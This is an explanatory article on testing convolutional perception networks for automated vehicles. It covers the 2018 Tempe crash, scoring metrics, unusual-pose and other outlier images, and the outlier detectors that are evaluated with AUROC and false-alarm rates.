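# Testing Convolutional Perception Networks on Their Own: Outlier Images and the Step to System Safety

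## What testing a perception network on its own means

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into estimates that the rest of a vehicle acts on, such as a pedestrian ahead or a position two metres left of the centre line. In component-level assessment, engineers examine the network by itself, usually by running it on stored images and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. In system-level assessment, they examine the whole vehicle while the network's outputs control its steering or braking. Component-level tests are cheaper, easier to repeat, and put nobody at risk. But the harm that matters comes from vehicles, so anyone who relies on a component-level result needs an argument connecting it to the vehicle's behaviour.

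### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much that argument has to cover. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's own data. The table condenses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

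| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
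| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from the goal typical of its class and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it ignored all positions recorded before the change. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Neither rule could predict that the woman would walk across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even that class would not have given her the goal of crossing, because Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The software could have extrapolated a crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

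The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then, braking could no longer prevent it, and the car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, at about 40 mph.

The perception component failed, since it never gave the right class in more than five seconds. But it had detected an object at about 350 feet (107 metres), and a car travelling at 44 mph can stop in roughly 41 metres while braking within Uber's own limits (a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³). A planner that kept past positions when the label changed would have had a moving obstacle to brake for. Uber's planner could also have coped with a steady, correct label. The system missed the crossing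 only because the labels kept changing and the planner discarded the object's past positions each time they did.

Other protections were missing too. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it took control of the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

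The Tempe crash is an imperfect test of an image network because the labels in the record came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the forward camera's recording shows the woman only about two seconds before impact. The pattern still carries over to cameras. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a chain, using terms from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the network, the network's output goes wrong, and the wrong output may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops despite the wrong output. The paper also lists objects that a network detects only sporadically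 from frame to frame as a difficulty for the component that tracks them, which is close to what happened in Tempe.

### Convolution, training and test data

Most networks that process images are convolutional. To a computer a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Here is a strip of image, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a filter of nine weights:

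```
pixels                 filter
10  10  10  90  90     -1  0  1
10  10  10  90  90     -1  0  1
10  10  10  90  90     -1  0  1
```

The sum over the first three columns is 3 × (10 − 10) = 0. It is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240 one column further right, and 240 again at the last position. The filter gives zero on a uniform area and a large number where dark meets bright along a vertical line. A layer of the network applies many such filters, typically sets negative sums to zero, and passes the resulting grids to the next layer, whose filters combine edges into larger patterns. The last layers use these patterns to compute the network's output.

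An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Engineers collect images labelled with the right answers and define a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. If an image shows a pedestrian and the network gives that class a probability of 0.2, the standard loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The result, as Willers and colleagues stress, is a set of correlations between pixels and labels, and it contains no concept of a pedestrian that an engineer could inspect.

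A network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so engineers hold other images back. They use a validation set to tune design choices such as the number of layers, and a test set, which should play no part in development, for the final score. If neighbouring frames of one video, which are nearly identical, are split between the training and test sets, the score will be too high. The score also gradually becomes inflated when developers keep returning to one test set until the network passes. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes, a collection of street images, as an example of careful division, with all images from a given city in the same set. Even an uninflated test score predicts performance on the road only to the extent that the network encounters the same mixture of images there as in the test set.

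### How engineers score a network

In classification, the network gives one label to a whole image, such as the type of a traffic sign. In detection, it draws boxes around objects and labels each box. In regression, it outputs a quantity, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and the natural score is the size of the error in metres.

Testing a detector first requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule sets a threshold for intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 50 × 100 = 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6. The predicted box counts as a hit if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7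 it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the network reports. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the network draws 90 boxes, 80 of which match a pedestrian, precision is 80/90, or 89%, and recall is 80/100, or 80%. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing how confident the network must be before a box counts.

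A confusion matrix holds more detail. It counts how often the network reported each possible class for each true class. The numbers here are invented:

| True class | Reported pedestrian | Reported bicycle | Reported vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (100) | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| Bicycle (50) | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Vehicle (850) | 1 | 4 | 845 |

The network classifies 972 of 1,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 97.2%, but mislabels 15% of pedestrians. Accuracy is high because vehicles are common and easy to classify. It depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. If the three classes were equally frequent and each class kept its current error rate, accuracy would fall to about 89.5%.

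Such averages can mislead in either direction. Willers and colleagues imagine a car travelling at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss hardly matters for safety, but common metrics count it the same as a miss right in front of the car, which makes the network look worse than it is. Abrecht and colleagues warn that averages can also make a network look better than it is, because a test set full of large, unobstructed objects can hide poor results on the difficult cases.

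These scores also don't show the order of the errors. Suppose ten pedestrians are each visible in ten frames, and a network has 90% recall. The confusion matrix is the same whether the network misses each pedestrian once, so that a tracker can fill the gap, or misses one pedestrian in all ten frames, in which case no tracker can recover that pedestrian.

### Rare, foreign and hostile images

The choice of test images depends on where engineers intend the vehicle to work. This is its operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions they designed the system for. In Tempe, Uber's domain covered urban and rural roads at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. A person walking a bicycle across an ordinary street at night falls within that domain. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company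 trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The event was uncommon, but Uber was still responsible for handling it.

An outlier image, or out-of-distribution image, is one unlike those in the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the operational design domain, though the network may not have learned it, while a Chinese sign is outside. The developer must show that the vehicle copes with the rare European sign. For the Chinese sign, the developer need only show that the vehicle will not encounter it or that something will detect that the vehicle has left its domain. An outlier detector, which runs during operation and flags inputs on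 which the network should not be trusted, can do this. A test that combines both kinds of sign into one score cannot show whether either requirement is met.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), reserves "outlier" for data outside the stated range of at least one operating parameter. It calls a rare but permitted value of one parameter, such as a very low sun, an "edge case", and rare values of two or more at once a "corner case". It uses "novelty" for data that satisfy every stated parameter but would fall outside the domain if the domain were described properly. Much research on image networks uses "outlier" for all of these, so a result about outliers in one paper may concern images that count as edge cases in another.

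Adversarial images differ from ordinary rare images because someone has altered them on purpose to make a network err, often in ways that look trivial to a person. The attacker need not break into the vehicle's computer. Willers and colleagues consider printed patches the greater worry for road vehicles, since an attacker can place one in the street. EASA gives the example of an image projected onto a runway, which leads a landing aid to report an object there. An adversarial image can be well within the operational design domain, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it on a clear afternoon. An operational profile is not much help either, because engineers can try to estimate how often low sun occurs, but an attacker picks the time and place and can repeat whatever worked before. A network's error rate on ordinary rare images is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attack, and the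 reverse is also true.

### Why checking the code is not enough

Conventional assurance of safety-critical software relies on tracing requirements to code. Engineers write a requirement, derive a design from it and write code to fit the design. Reviewers then check that every requirement has been implemented and that all the code traces back to a requirement. Uber's rule about discarding past positions was a design decision that a reviewer could find and question in this way, and Uber changed it after the crash.

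Reviewers of a learned classifier can still trace the program that carries out its multiplications, and that program may be flawless. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, and no particular group of weights implements the requirement "detect pedestrians". The requirement cannot be fully specified either, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. Engineers use learned networks precisely because the networks do not need such a description. Abrecht and colleagues write that a network's properties "are not specified but emerge after training".

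Regulators and standards bodies accept the point. Willers and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the established functional-safety standard for cars, does not cover wrong predictions from a network that is running without a fault; the later work that became ISO 21448 does. In aviation, EASA states that existing development assurance methods are "not adapted to cover learning processes". It proposes "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny to whether the data are correct and represent the conditions of use. EASA also adds a level between the whole system and the individual hardware or software item, called the AI/ML constituent, which has its own operational design domain. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at its two most demanding assurance levels.

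How to derive the component's operating conditions from the system's is less settled. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built their own method for defining both in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) because they found that EASA gave developers no further guidance. The rules are also unfinished. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous operation, to comment until August 12, 2026.

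### The safety case

Because developers cannot trace through the network's weights, they have to argue from other kinds of evidence. They usually do this in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. It starts from what the whole system must achieve. Engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and derive requirements for that component. People independent of the developers then test whether the network meets those requirements, using data not used in training.

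With the Tempe figures, a requirement that the car stop for pedestrians at 44 mph would become a requirement that the network report them from well beyond 41 metres and keep reporting them. That distance is based on an assumed braking limit, a dry road and a planner that uses the report at once. If any of these changes, the same test result supports a different conclusion about the car, or none. Closed-loop testing, where the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image, can expose some of these assumptions.

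Three questions therefore apply to any assessment of a perception network. First, did the engineers measure labels, boxes, distances, or how stable the network's answer is under small changes to the image? Second, which images did they use, and how do those compare with what the vehicle will encounter, including rare and adversarial images? Third, did they get from the measurement to a claim about the vehicle by simulation, calculation, or proof, or did they only assume that a better network makes a safer car?

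## Unusual poses and other outlier images that mislead classifiers

An outlier image can show a familiar object in an unusual pose. A school bus could be lying on its side after a crash on any road where school buses run, so the developer of a self-driving car has to show that the car copes with one. But people mostly photograph buses upright, so a network trained on those photographs gets few examples of other poses. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a component-level test on single images to measure how much recognition depends on the usual view.

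### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D computer models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that the network under test recognised well. Twenty were vehicles, such as a fire engine and a jeep, and the rest were mostly street objects, such as a traffic light. All 30 belonged to classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. The main network was Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier from Google that is 77.45% accurate on ImageNet.

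A renderer is a program that computes the picture a camera would take of a three-dimensional model. The team first rendered every object from 36 ordinary viewpoints, and Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of these pictures correctly. Without this check, later failures might only have meant that the network could not handle computer graphics.

They then drew poses at random. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The rotations are yaw, which turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch, which tips it forwards or backwards, and roll, which tips it sideways. Each angle could take any value in the full circle, and the object's centre could be anywhere in view, near or far. The background was plain grey, so the network could not use scenery as a clue. Each object appeared in a million poses under each of three levels of lighting.

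Inception-v3 labeled the median object correctly in 3.09% of poses. The rate was 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus, 26.32% for the street sign and 49.88% for the umbrella. Lighting made little difference. Across the 30 objects, the classifier used 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

The paper's summary describes this as a failure on 97% of the "pose space". The poses were random and do not represent traffic. They include many distant and upside-down objects, and the correct answers came mostly from poses close to the camera. Because the 97% is not based on an operational profile, it cannot serve as an error rate for any road. It does show that the network can handle only a small region of poses.

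Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and varied one of the six pose parameters at a time. Randomly changing only the pitch led to a wrong label 83% of the time. The median smallest change that caused an error was 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 degrees for roll and 10.31 degrees for yaw. A sideways shift of two pixels could also be enough. The starting poses came from the random search, so some may already have been close to failure. The results therefore do not show that a bus seen squarely from the front becomes unrecognisable when it tilts by eight degrees.

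### Do the errors carry over to other networks?

For each object, the team also collected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and gave them to two other convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so almost any set of poses would have given a similar result. Matching errors are better evidence. When ResNet-50 erred, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 27.7% of the time, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

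YOLOv3, a convolutional object detector trained on a different image collection, did well on other poses, so its result is more informative. The comparison used 13 objects that YOLOv3 could recognise in ordinary views.

| Poses given to YOLOv3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 93.8% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly | 81.0% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled | 24.5% |

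Results for individual objects varied widely around the average. On the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, YOLOv3 recognised the umbrella 67% of the time but the school bus only 0.3% of the time. Some of these poses may be hard for any viewer, and Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how well people recognise them.

To check whether the failures were an artefact of rendering, they found 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 mislabelled and rendered the matching object in the same pose. Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the rendered versions of photographs that looked unusual.

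The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on which poses the tester chooses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 17 objects, turning each object about one axis at a time and keeping its size fixed. Compared with near-upright views, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the network. When they rotated the objects about all three axes and also varied their size, the loss grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the accuracy on objects that were both rotated and resized. A network that is right 80% of the time on each change alone would then be right 64% of the time on both together. Testing one operating parameter at a time can therefore underestimate the loss in EASA's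 "corner cases", which are combinations of this kind.

Abbas and Deny also used videos of real objects, filmed by people walking around them. The average loss on these videos was only 5.2 points, perhaps because someone walking around a chair never sees it from underneath.

### Fooling images and harder versions of ImageNet

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a classifier can be highly confident about "fooling images", in which people cannot recognise the object. They generated images at random, ran them through AlexNet, kept those that raised its confidence in some class, altered these at random and repeated the process. Images that started as regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 classes after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural photographs. Images built from independent pixels reached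 a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. A road camera will hardly ever encounter such images by chance, so the experiment does not measure how often errors occur. It does show that high confidence does not prove that an image resembles the training data.

Three later test sets use images closer to those a camera might take. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs with added damage. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) lists 15 types of damage, including blur, weather effects and digital corruption. The correct label stays the same, so any loss of accuracy is due to the damage.

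Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the other two sets from unaltered photographs. For ImageNet-A, they gathered pictures of 200 known classes and discarded every one that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained, and the team picked 80 of these by hand after further sorting. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the selection, correctly labelled about 2% of the finished set's 7,500 images, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes. The team estimated that the graduate students who built the set scored about 90% on it.

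DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A dates from 2019, and much of it is due to how the images were selected. The filter removed about nine tenths of the dragonfly images, so ImageNet-A shows what hard images look like but gives little indication of how common they are. Still, DenseNet-121's failure on images that ResNet-50 misclassified is better evidence of shared weaknesses than AlexNet's 99.9% failure rate on rotated objects, because DenseNet-121 does well on ordinary pictures of the same objects. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applied a similar selection to object detectors.

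ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because ResNet-50 gave them a known label with high confidence. One example is a Tyrannosaurus, because the classes include Triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus. Every label the classifier can give is wrong, so the test is whether its confidence drops. Hendrycks and colleagues found that confidence separated these images from ordinary ones hardly better than chance.

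### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, bus and bicycle, the probability of a bus is

e^(bus score) / (e^(bus score) + e^(bicycle score)).

Suppose a network computes a single feature x from each image and uses x as the bus score and −x as the bicycle score. In the training images, buses have values of x between 1 and 2, and bicycles between −1 and −2.

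| x | Bus score | Bicycle score | Probability of a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 0.999999998 |

The image with x = 10 is unlike anything in the training set, yet it receives the highest probability. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which here grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, and does not account for how near the training images are. The overall level of the scores also has no effect. Scores of 4 and 0 give a probability of 0.982, and so do −8 and −12, although an image with the second pair of scores may match neither class.

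Convolutional networks can produce such extreme values because their filters multiply and add. A pattern that is stronger than in any training image, or repeated more often, can push a feature past its usual range. This fits the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues, many of which repeat one element. When they deleted some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell, though only slightly.

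Classifiers can assign high confidence to outlier images, but they usually do not. In the pose experiment, Inception-v3's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. The gap is large enough for some outlier detectors to use the softmax value as their signal, but any threshold would also reject many correct answers.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the training data lack such images. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in an object's class for those most similar to a misclassified pose, as measured by AlexNet's internal features, and found none that looked like it. Abbas and Deny's comparison also supports this explanation. Networks trained on far more images generally lost less accuracy, while convolutional networks and transformers (a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another) lost similar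 amounts. The best of the 38 networks, a convolutional network called Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on 300 million images. But a smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks trained on much less data, so the size of the network matters as well.

Retraining a classifier on unusual poses of some objects may help little with others. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned those particular objects, and perhaps the grey background, instead of what a bus looks like from below. The team suspected that training on many more objects might work better.

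Another explanation is that networks rely on cues that usually accompany an object and fail when those cues are misleading. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also cited an experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of ImageNet pictures and concluded that classifiers use texture more than shape.

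Background cannot explain Alcorn and colleagues' result, because they used a blank one, but it does play some part in other results. Abbas and Deny found that the weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background was rotated, while the strongest did better on rotated objects without the natural background.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that image classifiers rely on small details. The classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, probably because its legs resemble matches. People who saw the picture for 40 milliseconds mostly got it right, but they had trouble with a jellyfish that the classifiers recognised, perhaps from the pattern on its body. This interpretation is based on looking at examples, and the study did not vary texture and shape separately.

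Classifiers may also fail because they have to choose one of their known classes. This accounts for part of the trouble with ImageNet-O and fooling images, where every available label is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a "none of these" class. They retrained a handwritten-digit network with fooling images as an eleventh class, but could still produce new images that fooled it, even after repeating the process many times.

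Forced choice explains much less about errors on rotated objects, because the correct label was available. Even when Ollikka and colleagues gave five image classifiers only two labels per picture, one of them correct, the classifiers chose the right one only 67.1% of the time on unusual poses, compared with 50% for guessing. For known objects in strange positions, gaps in the training data and reliance on local detail are the better supported explanations, and both can be true. If the training images show only upright buses, training does little to make a network learn more than the details that identify an upright bus.

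### Newer and larger models

Ollikka and colleagues provide the human comparison that the earlier pose studies lacked. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each upright and in unusual poses. They gave the pictures and the two labels to people, the five image classifiers and several vision-language models (language models that also accept images).

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
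| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

Accuracy dropped sharply for all five classifiers, of which SWAG and ConvNeXt are convolutional and the other three are transformers. The test is somewhat unfair to them because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the remaining poses, the five averaged 80.0%, while people were right almost every time. Gemini's score shows that a machine can handle these poses. Its success might be due to different training data or to the chance to compare the picture with both labels before answering. The language models in the table date from 2024 and have since been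 replaced.

Viewpoint still affects large, recent models. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared how accurately general-purpose vision models, most of them transformers, mark out an object seen from new angles. Performance generally declined as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views. The recent DINOv3 was generally the best, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

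The most detailed evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes from a different sort of test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 multimodal language models on 544 short questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The scores cannot be compared with those in the table above, because none of the 18 models is a convolutional classifier or a detector for a vehicle, and the test includes no rotated ImageNet objects.

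The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as solved only if a model answered all four of its questions correctly on each of four tries. By this measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning before answering helped far less with images than with text. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's share of solved families from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test from the same month, also reports that multimodal models are consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

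Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong, and most of the images are computer-generated. As with ImageNet-A, the scores therefore measure performance on cases selected for model errors, not on everyday pictures.

This method of scoring consistency is also useful for vehicles. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy on single tries would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one and seldom on the others. Repeated mistakes on the same picture lower such a score less than scattered mistakes do, but they are worse on the road because a tracker cannot fill the gap and a second network that fails on the same pictures would not help.

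## Detectors that flag outlier images, measured on trained networks

An outlier detector is meant to warn the rest of the vehicle not to trust a classifier's label, for example when the classifier mislabels an overturned bus. It computes an anomaly score for every image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that the vehicle can slow down, rely on another sensor or alert a driver. Researchers mostly test the detector as they test classifiers, as a separate component run on stored images outside the vehicle.

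### How detectors compute an anomaly score

The simplest detectors take the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, and subtract it from 1, so an image with a top probability of 0.98 gets an anomaly score of 0.02. Another method, ODIN, first divides the class scores by a constant called the temperature. In a two-class network, scores of 5 and −5 give a probability of 0.99995, and scores of 10 and −10 give practically 1. At a temperature of 10, the same scores give 0.73 and 0.88, which are much easier to tell apart. ODIN also alters the image slightly, in a direction calculated from the network's gradients, because this affects the confidence on familiar images more than on outliers.

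Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The layers before the output reduce each image to a list of numbers, its features, and images of one class usually form a cluster. Distance-based methods assume that outliers lie far from these clusters (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024, *PaRCE*). One such measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how widely a cluster spreads in each direction. Suppose buses average 4 on one feature and 1 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the two features vary independently. An image at (6, 1) is two standard deviations from the centre. An image at (4, 2) is nearer in straight-line distance but ten standard deviations away, so it gets the higher anomaly score. The k-nearest-neighbours method instead measures the distance to the closest training images.

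OpenMax combines distance with output confidence. For each class, it averages the output scores of correctly classified training images and models how far the most distant ones lie from that average. If a new image lies unusually far from the average, OpenMax lowers the scores of the highest-scoring classes and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class.

A third family of detectors checks activation patterns, the values that units inside the network produce. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested a method called outside-of-the-box, which records the range of each unit's values for each class during training. If a unit stayed between 0.2 and 3.1 for stop signs in training, the detector raises an alarm when that unit produces 4.0 for a new image that the network labels "stop". Engineers can widen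 the range to reduce false alarms, but this lets more outliers through. A related method records only which units are on or off and flags combinations that never occurred in training.

Reconstruction detectors use a second network, often an autoencoder, to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. Because this network is trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as the anomaly score. Such a detector can work without access to the classifier, but it may then miss images that are easy to rebuild and still confuse the classifier. The pedestrian detector SMIRK has an autoencoder for this purpose, and the aircraft-taxiing network TaxiNet also has a run-time check.

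### AUROC, false alarms and base rates

Raising the threshold on a detector's anomaly score reduces false alarms but misses more outliers. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of familiar images flagged at each threshold. The area equals the chance that a random outlier has a higher anomaly score than a random familiar image.

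Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.4 and 0.9. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one outlier and one familiar image, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A value near zero means the familiar image has the higher score in almost every pair.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to what a vehicle's engineers need to know. It is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the outliers.

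Neither metric depends on how common outliers are, but the value of an alarm does. If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector with 95% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce these alarms in a million images:

| Type of image | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, a 5% rate means an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. The vehicle could wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, which would filter out isolated errors but not a harmless, odd shadow that sets off the detector for as long as it is in view.

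### Henriksson's experiments

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues studied whether a better classifier also makes outliers easier to detect. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and the newer DenseNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

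The team trained each network in three ways, each with 300 passes through the training images. The plain run used the original images, the second added random changes such as shifts and crops, and the third also varied the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. The team saved a version of the network every ten passes and attached two detectors to it, OpenMax and a baseline that uses only output confidence. The table shows the most accurate version from each run.

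| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.2% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG16, altered images and varied learning rate | 92.0% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.1% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| DenseNet, altered images and varied learning rate | 94.6% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

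Across the saved versions, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy, but in VGG16's last run, accuracy rose slightly while AUROC fell with both detectors. Henriksson and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting late in training, when a network adapts too closely to its training images. They also report that the most accurate versions missed more outliers. That evidence is weak, because the miss rates, as they define them, are mathematically incompatible with the AUROC values in the same table.

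These detectors performed much worse than the one in the base-rate example. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, no combination in the table caught more than 42% of the outliers.

A larger study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), added two Wide ResNets, which are also convolutional, and the ODIN detector. It also added two outlier sets, photographs of house numbers and images of random coloured noise, for a total of three sets of 10,000 images each. The table gives the baseline detector's AUROC, followed by its false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

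| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7% / 57.2% | 95.3% / 12.8% | 99.0% / 3.3% |
| VGG16 | 84.9% / 59.7% | 89.3% / 31.4% | 33.0% / 97.7% |
| Wide ResNet 28 | 87.6% / 46.3% | 88.8% / 26.7% | 97.7% / 4.0% |
| Wide ResNet 40 | 86.5% / 58.1% | 89.5% / 28.0% | 83.8% / 23.5% |

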